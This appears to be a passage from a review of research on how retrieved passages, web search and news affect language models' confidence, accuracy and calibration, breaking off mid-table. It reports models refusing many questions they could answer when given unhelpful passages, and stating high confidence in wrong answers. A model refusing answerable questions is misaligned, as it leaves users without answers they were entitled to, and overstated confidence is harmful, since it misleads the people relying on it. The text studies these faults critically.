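Misleading passages did by far the most damage. On Natural Questions and Bamboogle, the two datasets that Liu and colleagues analysed most closely, these passages raised ECE by 32 points for Llama and 35 for the DeepSeek version. Average confidence stayed about level, so most of the increase must have come from a large loss of accuracy that the models' confidence did not reflect. Their confidence also no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

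Confidence was even less useful on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. When the supporting passage came first, Llama's AUROC was 0.29, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the two misleading passages both support it and outnumber the supporting passage. Llama may have been relying on how many passages supported each answer.

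In other cases, the passages contradict each other openly. One question asked which planet an alien character in *The Simpsons* came from. The supporting passage named Rigel VII, and the two misleading ones named Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama's output included a note that the passages conflicted, but it gave Omicron Persei 8 as the answer with 80% confidence. Three conflicting passages justify only about 33% confidence in any one of the planets if there is no other knowledge to go on.

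A calibrated reader would also do badly in some of these experiments. Someone using a reference work that is right 95% of the time can reasonably be 95% confident in its answers, but would be wrong on every question if an experimenter falsified every passage. Liu and colleagues also gave Llama misleading passages and no supporting ones, and its ECE was 0.78. That figure mostly measures how much Llama relies on its documents. Whether it relies on them too much depends on how often real documents are wrong, which the experiment could not measure. Overconfidence when documents openly contradict each other is better evidence of a fault, because the contradiction is present in the model's input.

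### When a document contradicts what the model knows

A misleading passage can also contradict an answer the model would otherwise get right. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Fanar 9B, a model built mainly for Arabic. They sampled 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions and used GPT-4.1 mini to write misleading passages for them. Each model answered every question 15 times with no passage, with a correct one and with a misleading one.

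Most answers were right with the correct passages and wrong with the misleading ones. The researchers picked out the questions that a model got right more than 60% of the time from memory but less than 40% of the time with the misleading text. Uncertainty stayed low on these questions, and for Qwen and Gemma it was lower than when they had answered correctly from memory, with the biggest shift in Gemma. It should have risen if the models' own knowledge had weighed against the passage.

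However, the measure of uncertainty can give quite a different impression from token confidence. It uses the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. If the *K* highest scores are *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, the uncertainty is *K* divided by the sum of (*a* + 1) over those scores, so higher scores mean less uncertainty. Token confidence depends instead on the differences between scores.

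In the researchers' own example, they asked Qwen who the president of the United States was. Without a passage, it began its answer with "Joe", which had a raw score of 30.6. When they added a false sentence to the prompt stating that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the first token of that name scored 45.3. The score rose by almost half, but the top token's probability among the five tokens shown rose only from 98% to nearly 100%. The false sentence mainly changed which answer Qwen was almost certain of.

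The selection of questions also favours this result, because the passage was most persuasive on the questions where it changed a model's answer. The model's confidence may therefore be higher on these questions than on others with misleading passages. But these questions also matter most to a user, who would have received the right answer if the system had retrieved nothing.

Liu and colleagues propose that when retrieved passages contradict a model's memory, the model should set them aside, answer from memory and state the confidence it would have had without them. They built a training method on this rule and two others. They admit that the passages may be right and the model's memory out of date, but defend the rule as a cautious way to keep confidence under control.

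In the example about the president, Qwen's answer from memory, Joe Biden, was already out of date. A true passage naming the new president would have contradicted that answer just as the false one did. People use retrieval largely to correct such errors, so a model that always kept its answer from memory would lose much of the benefit. It would make more sense for the model to lower its confidence in both answers until other evidence, such as the passage's date or source, shows which is right.

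### Unhelpful passages

Unhelpful passages are a better test of whether text alone raises confidence. In one example from the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the question was which party the American president who entered the Paris climate agreement belonged to. The supporting passage named Barack Obama and the Democratic Party. A related but unhelpful passage was about global climate negotiations, and an irrelevant one was about making sourdough bread.

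Adding two passages of either kind to the supporting one raised both models' average stated confidence and their ECE on Natural Questions and Bamboogle. This suggests that the models became more overconfident, and Liu and colleagues conclude that even completely irrelevant text gives models false certainty.

The increase in ECE was fairly small, however, averaging 5 to 7 points for Llama and 1 to 2 for the DeepSeek version across all four datasets. Llama's ECE of 0.16 with irrelevant passages means it was at most 16 points overconfident on average. The researchers compared the conditions by ECE, AUROC and average confidence, but not accuracy, so some of the increase in ECE may come from extra wrong answers. AUROC fell more clearly, from 0.68 to 0.55 for Llama with irrelevant passages. But models make few mistakes with a supporting passage, so this figure is based on a limited number of wrong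 answers.

Ozaki and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that irrelevant documents rarely raised confidence and took this as a sign that models can tell whether a document bears on the answer. But they counted all nine models, including those that couldn't use a supporting passage. For those models, steady confidence after an irrelevant passage isn't evidence that they can tell it is irrelevant.

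The effect of three irrelevant passages varied widely among the five models that did use the supporting passage. Phi-3.5's average confidence rose from 57% to 85% while its accuracy stayed at 52%. Its confidence in its wrong answers rose from 51% to 80%. This is the clearest case among these experiments of a model showing the pattern Oskamp found in people. The hard-easy effect can't explain it, because accuracy did not change.

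The position of the irrelevant passages also mattered for Phi-3.5. Its calibration error was 34 points when the three passages came before the question and 43 points when the same passages came between the question and the options. In the second position, they reduced its accuracy to 39%.

Given irrelevant passages, Qwen2.5-72B became only about 3 points more confident, but its accuracy fell from 60% to 46%, so its overconfidence grew from 2 points to 20. Its confidence should have fallen, because the passages made the questions harder for it. Qwen2.5-14B's overconfidence stayed at about 12 points. Llama 2's overconfidence grew by 6 points, and that of Meditron, a medical model based on Llama 2, grew by 3.

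Passages that look useful but aren't may do more harm than obviously irrelevant ones. Zhou and colleagues used a search system to find passages that resembled the question in wording and meaning but didn't answer it. When models received ten of these and no supporting passage, their confidence became widely scattered rather than simply rising, and their accuracy fell on questions they had answered reliably from memory. This left them strongly overconfident.

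They also refused to answer much more often. Qwen2.5-7B refused 2.7% of questions without passages and 36.3% with the ten unhelpful passages, including over a third of the questions it should have been able to answer. Counting refusals as incorrect, it answered 40% of the questions correctly without passages and 11% with the unhelpful ones. Replacing one unhelpful passage with a supporting one raised the share of correct answers to 86% and ended the refusals.

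Qwen did respond differently when its documents lacked the answer, but it refused questions it could have answered and got most of the others wrong. It would have done better to ignore the documents and answer from memory.

### Why the experiments disagree about irrelevant passages

Liu's and Ozaki's teams both added two irrelevant passages to a supporting one, but they used different models, tasks and measures of confidence. Confidence rose in Liu's experiment, while in Ozaki's it changed by about 3 points or less for each of the five models in the table.

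The measure alone can't explain the disagreement, because Phi-3.5's token confidence rose by 28 points when it was given only irrelevant passages, and stated confidence doesn't always rise with unhelpful text. Zhou and colleagues used several measures on the same models. When Llama went from no passages to ten unhelpful ones, the Brier score for agreement worsened from 0.127 to 0.192, but the score for stated confidence improved with all four prompts, going from 0.445 to 0.139 with the simplest one.

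These scores leave out the questions that Llama refused to answer. Since it refused more often with the unhelpful passages, the two scores may cover different questions, and some of the improvement may come from excluding the hard ones. The conclusion still depends on which measure is used, because agreement and stated confidence moved in opposite directions under the same conditions.

Llama also seems to have stated lower confidence when none of its passages gave an answer. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, its ECE was 0.26 with only related passages and 0.27 with only irrelevant ones, compared with 0.54 in a separate test with no passages. If the two tests are comparable, unhelpful passages improved Llama's calibration on their own but worsened it when they accompanied a supporting passage. Perhaps a passage that names an answer raises the model's confidence more when the others offer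 no alternative, but nobody has tested this explanation.

Differences between models are a better-supported explanation. In Ozaki and colleagues' experiment, three irrelevant passages raised Phi-3.5's average confidence by 28 points and lowered Qwen2.5-14B's by 2, even though the questions, passages and measure were the same. That difference is larger than any discrepancy between the two experiments' results. Liu and colleagues ran their controlled comparison on two models derived from Llama 3.1 8B, so a quirk of that model could have shaped both results. Ozaki and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, but it scored about the same as guessing, so its results can't show whether it has such a quirk.

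The task may matter too. Liu and colleagues' models wrote out their reasoning, and could discuss each passage, before stating a confidence, while Ozaki and colleagues' models chose an option immediately. Kim and Kang found that preceding text shifted token confidence much less when the answer was a single letter, which may partly explain why the second experiment found smaller effects. A proper test would measure both stated and token confidence in the same models on the same questions, with and without reasoning.

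### Ordinary search results

In practice, search systems return a mix of good and bad passages. Liu and colleagues gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the top three results from a search of Wikipedia. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When they reasoned step by step, every model had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.4.

But the models' confidence was an even poorer guide to their accuracy without search results. With the same simple prompt, adding keyword search results reduced ECE for all four models.

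| Model | ECE without search results | ECE with search results | AUROC without | AUROC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek version of Llama 8B | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek version of Qwen 7B | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that passages about the people or things in a question may help a model recall relevant facts and detect gaps in its knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the search results made more answers correct, which would have lowered ECE by itself. The rise in AUROC fits the first explanation a little better, because having more correct answers doesn't by itself make confidence better at separating them from wrong ones, but the rise was only 0.01 for Qwen.

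These results are consistent with the damage from unhelpful passages. The controlled experiment compared a supporting passage alone with the same passage alongside unhelpful ones, while this one compared a mixture of passages with no passages. A search can leave a model better calibrated than it was from memory, but less well calibrated than it would have been with only the useful result.

The improvement may not hold for other measures of confidence. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier research found that most methods based on token probabilities or repeated answers had a higher ECE with retrieval than without.

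The newest models may also behave differently from these small ones. In Sánchez's experiment on models from 2026, accuracy still fell more than confidence with extra documents. But the models chose which files to read, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the documents.

### Do models notice when the documents don't contain the answer?

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, asked whether the documents contain enough information to answer the question. They call the context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even if that answer is false. A single misleading passage can therefore be sufficient. Documents that contradict each other are insufficient unless they give a way to decide between the answers.

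A document can be on the right topic without containing enough information to answer the question. For example, a document stating that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't enough to determine where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if it also states that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, knowing that Ali lives in Paris isn't enough to determine the country, since it could be Paris, France, or Paris, Texas, but a mention of a weekend train from Paris to Marseille shows that it is France.

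This definition is practical because someone running a question-answering system can check whether the documents suffice without knowing the right answers. Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro one worked example and had it make this judgment on 115 difficult cases. Its judgments matched human labels in 93% of them, compared with 81% for checking whether the known right answer appeared in the text.

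They then used these judgments to study Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best models of 2024, and the smaller open model Gemma 2 27B. The questions came from three datasets, and in one, the retrieved text was insufficient for 55% of questions.

The three large models abstained less often once they had documents.

| Model | Abstention without documents | Abstention with documents |
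|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Joren and colleagues suggest that having any documents at all may have made the models more confident. This is plausible, but abstention is only an indirect sign of confidence. Some of the drop in abstention was also justified, because the documents did answer many of the questions. Gemini's 100% abstention rate is especially hard to interpret as a level of confidence. Models could answer many of the questions from memory, so Gemini was probably responding to the prompt's wording when it abstained on all of them.

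The models' behavior with insufficient documents is more informative. If they had recognized that the documents were insufficient, they should have abstained unless they could answer from memory. The large models answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly, depending on the model and the dataset. On the rest, they generally gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Claude abstained more than the other two but also answered fewer of these questions correctly.

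Without documents, Gemini answered none of the questions, so it gave no wrong answers. Claude answered only 16% of them, so it could have been wrong on at most 16%. With documents, both models gave many more correct answers and many more wrong ones. GPT-4o already answered about two-thirds of the questions without documents, so adding them had much less effect on how often it answered.

Models sometimes answer correctly even when their documents are insufficient, so a system shouldn't abstain in every such case. Joren and colleagues found that models had often learned the answer in training or could supply a missing fact themselves. On yes-or-no questions, they could also guess. A document could help without containing the answer, for example by clarifying which person an ambiguous question was about.

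The models also gave some wrong answers when the documents contained everything they needed, and they usually answered wrongly more often than they abstained. Some of these errors were failures to combine several facts or do arithmetic. Others may not have been the model's mistakes, because the document gave a different answer from the dataset's official one.

Abstention fell with documents in the *Sufficient Context* experiment, whereas Qwen2.5-7B's rose sharply in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Qwen's documents were all unhelpful, while those in the *Sufficient Context* experiment were a mixture. Gemini had also refused every question without documents and Qwen almost none, so Gemini's refusals could not rise and Qwen's could hardly fall.

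Joren and colleagues also tested whether the models' confidence already reflected missing information. They tried to predict wrong answers from a model's confidence alone, then from its confidence together with a judgment of whether the documents contained enough information to answer the question. If confidence had fully reflected the quality of the documents, adding this judgment would not have improved the predictions. On HotpotQA, it improved them for most of the range they tested. It added nothing for Gemma on the multi-step questions of another dataset, Musique, where the model was right only 18% of the time and most of the predictable errors could already be identified from its confidence alone.

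## What happens to confidence when a model searches the web itself?

A search agent writes its own queries, so its context depends partly on its own tentative answers. It may search for one of those answers and find pages that seem to support it. But it can also run more searches to check an answer in which it has low confidence, which a model limited to a fixed set of documents cannot do.

Search usually makes agents more accurate, but it can make them more confident in the answers they still get wrong. Whether their overconfidence grows or shrinks depends largely on how good the search results are.

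### Searching compared with running code

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, in three settings. The model answered from memory, was prompted to use a tool, or used the tool after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts.

For factual questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the model could use a search engine, which appears to have searched a stored 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web. For mathematics problems from MATH-500 and two years of AIME, a difficult American school competition, the model could write and run Python code.

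For each setting, the researchers averaged the model's stated confidence over the questions it got wrong in all three settings. Search corrects some errors, so an average over all the wrong answers in each setting could have changed merely because the corrected questions had dropped out. Each cell in the table shows accuracy on all the questions, then average confidence on the shared wrong ones.

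| Questions | Tool | From memory | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% / 87.9% | 34.3% / 90.1% | 43.1% / 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% / 85.9% | 22.4% / 91.1% | 27.4% / 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% / 96.8% | 4.4% / 91.5% | 18.2% / 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% / 96.8% | 5.8% / 90.4% | 19.8% / 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% / 97.1% | 48.6% / 91.3% | 77.0% / 89.0% |

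Unlike Oskamp's judges, the model became more accurate with search and training. Its accuracy on Natural Questions almost tripled, but its confidence in the shared wrong answers also rose by 7 points.

Even a calibrated judge could show this pattern, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is a better test. The trained agent had an expected calibration error of 0.528 on Natural Questions, so it was at most 53 points overconfident. If the model's average confidence from memory was close to 88%, it was about 72 points overconfident without search. Search and training therefore probably reduced its overconfidence on these questions.

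The result on HotpotQA is closer to Oskamp's. Accuracy rose by 9 points and confidence in the shared errors rose by 11, so the gap probably stayed around 70 points.

Using code lowered the model's confidence in its shared errors on all three sets of problems. But when the model was only prompted to use code, its accuracy fell by 8 to 15 points and its confidence in those errors fell by only 5 or 6 points, so its overconfidence probably grew. Only the trained model became both more accurate and less sure of its errors, and its expected calibration error (ECE) on the AIME problems was still about 0.69.

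Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the tools' feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question. They suggest that having searched then makes the agent more confident.

This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effects of the task and the training. Nobody tested the model with code on the factual questions or with search on the mathematics. The model was also about 97% confident in its wrong mathematics answers from the start, so its confidence could hardly rise. Training may have changed confidence by itself, since most of the increase on Natural Questions came between the prompted and trained settings. The prompt alone raised confidence by 2 points on Natural Questions and 5 on HotpotQA. All these results come from one small model.

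The quality of the search results made a larger difference. On 1,000 other factual questions, the trained agent was right 34.8% of the time with the stored Wikipedia and 76.2% with a commercial web-search service. Its ECE with Wikipedia was 0.61, nearly all of it overconfidence. With web search, it could have been at most 24 points overconfident, even if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer.

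### Coding agents are overconfident too

Access to code doesn't guarantee good calibration, but some older evidence suggests that it helps. *Program-Aided Reasoners (better) Know What They Know* (2023) found that models were better calibrated when they reasoned by writing programs than when they reasoned in ordinary text.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks that typically required changes to several files. Separate agents built on the same models estimated each attempt's probability of success. Some saw the work in progress, while others saw only the task and the finished change to the code, called a patch.

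| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of the work | At 50% | At 75% | After seeing only the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Unlike Oskamp's judges, the agents watching the work became less confident as they saw more of it, and Opus 4.5 ended up underconfident. But the agents' estimates fell by about the same amount whether the attempt succeeded or failed, so the drop was little help in identifying the failures.

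Seeing a finished patch could make an agent overconfident. In one case, an agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was having to choose the right setting name without an outside reference. Another agent, shown a plausible patch that in fact failed, put the probability at 82%.

Across all the tasks, estimates made before any work began separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after seeing the patch, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Opus 4.5, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. Seeing the patch did not always raise confidence, since Gemini's average estimate was already 99% before the work began.

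The estimating agents could read the code but not run it, so the experiment can't show whether error messages and test results would have corrected their confidence, as Xuan and colleagues' explanation would predict.

### Questions that take many searches

OpenAI's BrowseComp is a set of questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) has 289 similar questions for the Chinese web. In one, the model must name a television drama, given when one actress started her career, where another actress's husband comes from and when the leading man appeared on a New Year gala.

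The researchers tested commercial search products and bare models, which answered from memory. The last column of the table gives the upper limit on average confidence, which is accuracy plus ECE. Average confidence equals this limit if a model is overconfident at every level of confidence.

| System | Search | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 23.2% | 59% | 82% |
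| DeepSeek (Deep Think) | Yes | 7.6% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 8.7% | 72% | 81% |
| DeepSeek (Standard) | Yes | 4.8% | 66% | 71% |
| Doubao (Standard) | Yes | 18.7% | 37% | 56% |
| Doubao (Deep Search) | Yes | 26.0% | 61% | 87% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Yes | 42.9% | 9% | 52% |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was almost 16 points lower with search than without it. Zhou, Leon and colleagues suggest that unreliable web pages overrode correct answers from the model's memory. They also report that search increased calibration error, in line with the original BrowseComp results. But R1's average confidence probably fell too, by about 10 points. The search results seem to have made its answers worse without lowering its confidence enough, much as misleading passages did in the experiments with supplied documents.

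DeepSeek's standard product had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the bare V3 model. The product probably ran V3. If so, search reduced calibration error for one DeepSeek model and increased it for the other.

OpenAI's Deep Research was the most accurate system and by far the best calibrated. It searched repeatedly, while DeepSeek's product searched only once per question. But repeated searching alone can't explain Deep Research's calibration. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot made by ByteDance, was 7 points more accurate in its Deep Search mode than in its standard mode, but its ECE was 24 points higher. So its confidence must have risen far more than its accuracy, unless much of the error in standard mode was underconfidence.

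These comparisons don't isolate the effect of search, because a search product may also differ from the bare model in its training, hidden instructions and even the underlying model. The researchers also told the bare models, but not the products, to answer from their own knowledge instead of refusing. Products tended to follow the requested answer format less reliably, and under the grading instructions, a missing confidence score counted as 100%. If the people who recorded the products' answers followed the same rule, some of the apparent overconfidence may come from missing scores.

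### The same models with search on and off

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) used a better design. In its latest version, which reports experiments from August 2026, four models answered 783 factual questions twice, once with their built-in web search switched off and once with it available. Both times, the prompt used the same wording to ask the models to state their confidence.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | ECE without search | ECE with search |
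|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Kale concludes that search made all four models systematically overconfident, but these figures can't support that conclusion. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time with search, so it could be at most 9.3 points overconfident on average, because average confidence can't exceed 100%. Its ECE was 17 points, so overconfidence can't account for all of the error. The other three models' ECEs with search also exceed their maximum possible overconfidence.

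Either the models were underconfident in many of their correct answers, or the accuracy and calibration figures don't describe the same set of answers. The Brier scores have the same problem, since Sonnet 4.6's score of 0.41 with search would require very low confidence in many of its correct answers. The gain in accuracy may well be real, but the experiment doesn't show that search inflated confidence.

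*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well models judge experts' confidence in scientific statements. Models that could search were 89.3% accurate, compared with 48.7% for models that only reasoned. *TimeSeek* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, cites the paper as evidence that search improves calibration, but the result doesn't show that a model's confidence in its own answers is well calibrated.

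### Better search results, longer searches

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested the same agents on the same questions with different search engines. The agents searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents for answers to 830 BrowseComp questions. One search engine matched keywords, and a stronger one matched passages by meaning.

| Model | Accuracy, keyword search | Accuracy, stronger search | Calibration error, keyword search | Calibration error, stronger search |
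|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 13.5% | 9.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 69.0% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 22.0% | 12.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% | 46.5% | 40.3% |

The stronger search engine made all nine models with confidence scores more accurate, and it reduced calibration error for all of them except o3 and Qwen3-32B.

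GPT-4.1's confidence seems to have risen too, but by less than its accuracy, which rose by 21 points. If the model was overconfident throughout and its confidence hadn't changed, its calibration error would also have fallen by 21 points. It fell by 14, which suggests that confidence rose by about 7. o3's calibration error rose by 4 points, but the figures don't show whether it was overconfident or underconfident.

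Reading more of each document had a less favourable effect. The agents normally saw only the first 512 tokens of each document. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, but its calibration error stayed at about 54%. Its average confidence must therefore have risen roughly as much as its accuracy, to around 98% if nearly all the error was overconfidence.

Calibration results were mixed when models searched more. GPT-OSS models have an adjustable reasoning level, and they also search more at higher levels. With the stronger search engine, the 120-billion-parameter version went from 2 searches per question to 18 and its accuracy rose from 25% to 43%, but its calibration error stayed near 41%. The 20-billion-parameter version's calibration error fell from 36% to 28% as its searches increased from 2 to 24. Since reasoning and searching increased together,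 neither result isolates the effect of search.

Making the evidence harder to use had the opposite effect from improving the search engine. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) translated documents from the same collection into other languages. The agents generally searched more but still lost 16 to 23 points of accuracy. Their calibration error also rose, so their confidence didn't fully reflect the added difficulty.

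### How far to trust a highly confident agent

Agents can be badly overconfident and still give higher confidence to their better answers. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 on BrowseComp with live web search. At 90% to 94% stated confidence, the better of the two models was right only 53% of the time. Below 70% confidence, they were almost never right. Above 95%, their accuracy was more than double their overall average, which was about 30% for DeepSeek.

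The prompt may have encouraged some of this overconfidence. It told the models to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find one.

Ou and colleagues used the ranking to decide when an agent should try again. If its confidence was below a set threshold, the agent made another attempt, up to ten in total. Each new attempt started from scratch in one version, and from a summary of what the agent had already found in another.

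On BrowseComp, GPT-OSS-120B needed an average of 3.8 attempts to reach the required confidence when it started each one from scratch, and it got 52.1% of the questions right. With summaries, it needed only 3.3 attempts but got 48.7% right. The researchers warn that a summary can make an agent overconfident when its first answer was wrong. The difference is small, though, and on the Chinese questions DeepSeek needed slightly more attempts with summaries.

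### Agents from 2026

*K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 300 questions about Korea, allowing each model ten searches per question. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate at 45.7%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 32%.

Three models had nearly the same accuracy but very different calibration. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini each answered 30% or 31% of the questions correctly, with ECEs of 18%, 27% and 38%. They had the same questions and search engine and about the same success, so the differences in calibration must come from how the models behaved or stated their confidence, not from the difficulty of the questions. No model answered without search, so the experiment doesn't show whether search widened the gap.

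Nine of the ten models searched more before wrong answers than before correct ones. GPT-5.5, for example, averaged 9.2 searches before wrong answers and 7.1 before correct ones. The extra searches didn't necessarily cause the errors, since harder questions take longer, but a long list of searches isn't evidence that an answer is right.

Lee and colleagues also read the agents' searches to see what went wrong. In one common pattern, an agent settled on a plausible candidate before checking all the clues, then searched only for more about that candidate. Its answer could look well supported even though it didn't fit part of the question. For example, one question required the agent to identify a drama and then find a song from its soundtrack. The agent settled on the wrong drama and returned a song from that one. Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether confidence rose during these searches,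 so this is only a possible cause of overconfidence.

### Questions that no search can answer

An agent should recognise when searching won't help. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no definite answer. Of that half, some were about the future, some rested on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some were ambiguous, such as a question about the capital of Georgia that didn't specify whether it meant the country or the American state.

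With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from about 56% to 69%. On the unanswerable ones, the average rate of correct abstention fell from about 54% to 48%. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose rate dropped from 61% to 28%. The other eight models' rates fell by only about 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, abstained correctly slightly more often with search.

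The effect also grew with the number of searches allowed. When the researchers raised the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, but its correct abstentions on unanswerable questions kept declining. Abstention is easier to interpret here than in the experiment by Joren and colleagues, because withholding a definite answer was always the right response to the unanswerable questions.

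Models abstained more often when the search results contained evidence that they should not answer. Such evidence may be rare on the web. A search for the winner of the 2030 World Cup will return many pages about the tournament, but few will state that nobody knows who will win.

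## Does more information help or hurt model forecasts and diagnoses?

Forecasting and diagnosis are the tasks most like those of Slovic's handicappers and Oskamp's judges. A model can't look up whether an event will happen next month, so it has to decide how much each piece of information matters.

News improved some models' forecasts and worsened others'. It made one small model expect far too many events to happen, which is a different fault from overconfidence. Extra clinical information usually makes models' diagnoses more accurate. It often makes them more confident too, but few experiments measured both accuracy and confidence well enough to compare with Oskamp's results.

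### News and the drift towards "yes"

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) gave two small open models 500 questions from prediction websites, such as whether China would lift its ban on Bitcoin by June 30. The forecast dates all fell after the models' training data ended, and 15% of the events happened. Most of the paper is about how fabricated articles can sway such forecasts, but it also reports how the models did with ordinary news.

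For the forecasts with news, a program searched 17.4 million articles for relevant ones from the previous 60 days. The model rated their relevance, summarised up to ten and made five forecasts, of which the researchers used the median. For ECE and AUROC in the table, the forecast serves as the confidence, and an event that happened counts as a correct answer.

| Model | News | Average forecast | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
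|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 33% | 0.159 | 0.183 | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 49% | 0.250 | 0.343 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, cautious prompt | Yes | 39% | 0.184 | 0.242 | 0.744 |
| Hermes 3 8B | No | 42% | 0.192 | 0.270 | 0.719 |
| Hermes 3 8B | Yes | 48% | 0.226 | 0.325 | 0.750 |

When Qwen was given news, its Brier score was no better than if it had answered 50% to every question. Answering 15% to every question would have scored 0.127, better than any run in the table. The prediction websites' prices scored 0.074.

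Yet Qwen's forecasts did not become more confident. A forecast of 33% means 67% confidence that the event won't happen, while a forecast of 49% means only 51% confidence. Many extreme forecasts in both directions could also average near 50%, but they can't explain much of the worse accuracy here. If Qwen had given its average forecast for every question, its Brier score would have gone from 0.160 without news to 0.243 with it, close to what happened.

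The ECE figures support this. Each is within one percentage point of the average forecast minus 15%, so nearly all the error came from forecasts that were too high. This error is related to overconfidence, because the added text moved the forecasts further than it should have. But it moved them towards "yes", so when Qwen had initially given an event a low probability, its forecast usually became less confident.

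The news did contain useful information, since AUROC rose slightly for both models. They ranked events by likelihood a little better, but their probability estimates got worse.

One possible reason for the drift is that journalists write about things that might happen. For example, a proposal to lift a ban gets more coverage than a ban nobody is trying to lift. Lu and Zhang suggest that Qwen treated any report on the topic as strong evidence. The average forecast was 20% on questions with no retrieved documents and 46% on those with three to five. But these were different questions, and events with more coverage may be more likely to happen.

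### Balanced articles, and one document at a time

Lu and Zhang also tested adding text that favoured neither answer. They told Qwen to invent five articles for each question that gave equal weight to developments on both sides. Adding these articles raised the average forecast by 3 to 7 points and worsened the Brier score in all three set-ups (from 0.250 to 0.272 for Qwen with the ordinary prompt).

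An article that makes both outcomes look equally plausible overstates the chance of an event that is only 15% likely, so this result doesn't necessarily show that any text on the topic pushes forecasts up. Some of the articles also weren't balanced. One, for a question about whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent, reported two subpoenas from regulators and a shortage of reserves. A sensible reader who believed it would also have raised the forecast.

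The news hurt Qwen's forecasts less when it read the documents separately. Qwen made one forecast from each document and one without any, and the researchers took the median. This improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, which was still much worse than the 0.159 Qwen achieved without any news. With separate reading, the effects of different documents can't build up within a single forecast, and a few alarming articles can't move the median much if most of the others are dull.

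The cautious prompt in the table helped more. It told Qwen that most questions of this kind resolve "no" and that coverage of a possibility isn't evidence that it will happen. But this version also used stricter relevance rules and at most five documents, so the wording may not be the only reason it helped more. The prompt also gave Qwen a strong hint about how rare the events were.

### Where news helped and where it hurt

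*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested larger models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction websites, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets published before each question was written. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models.

| Topic | Accuracy without news | Accuracy with news |
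|---|---|---|
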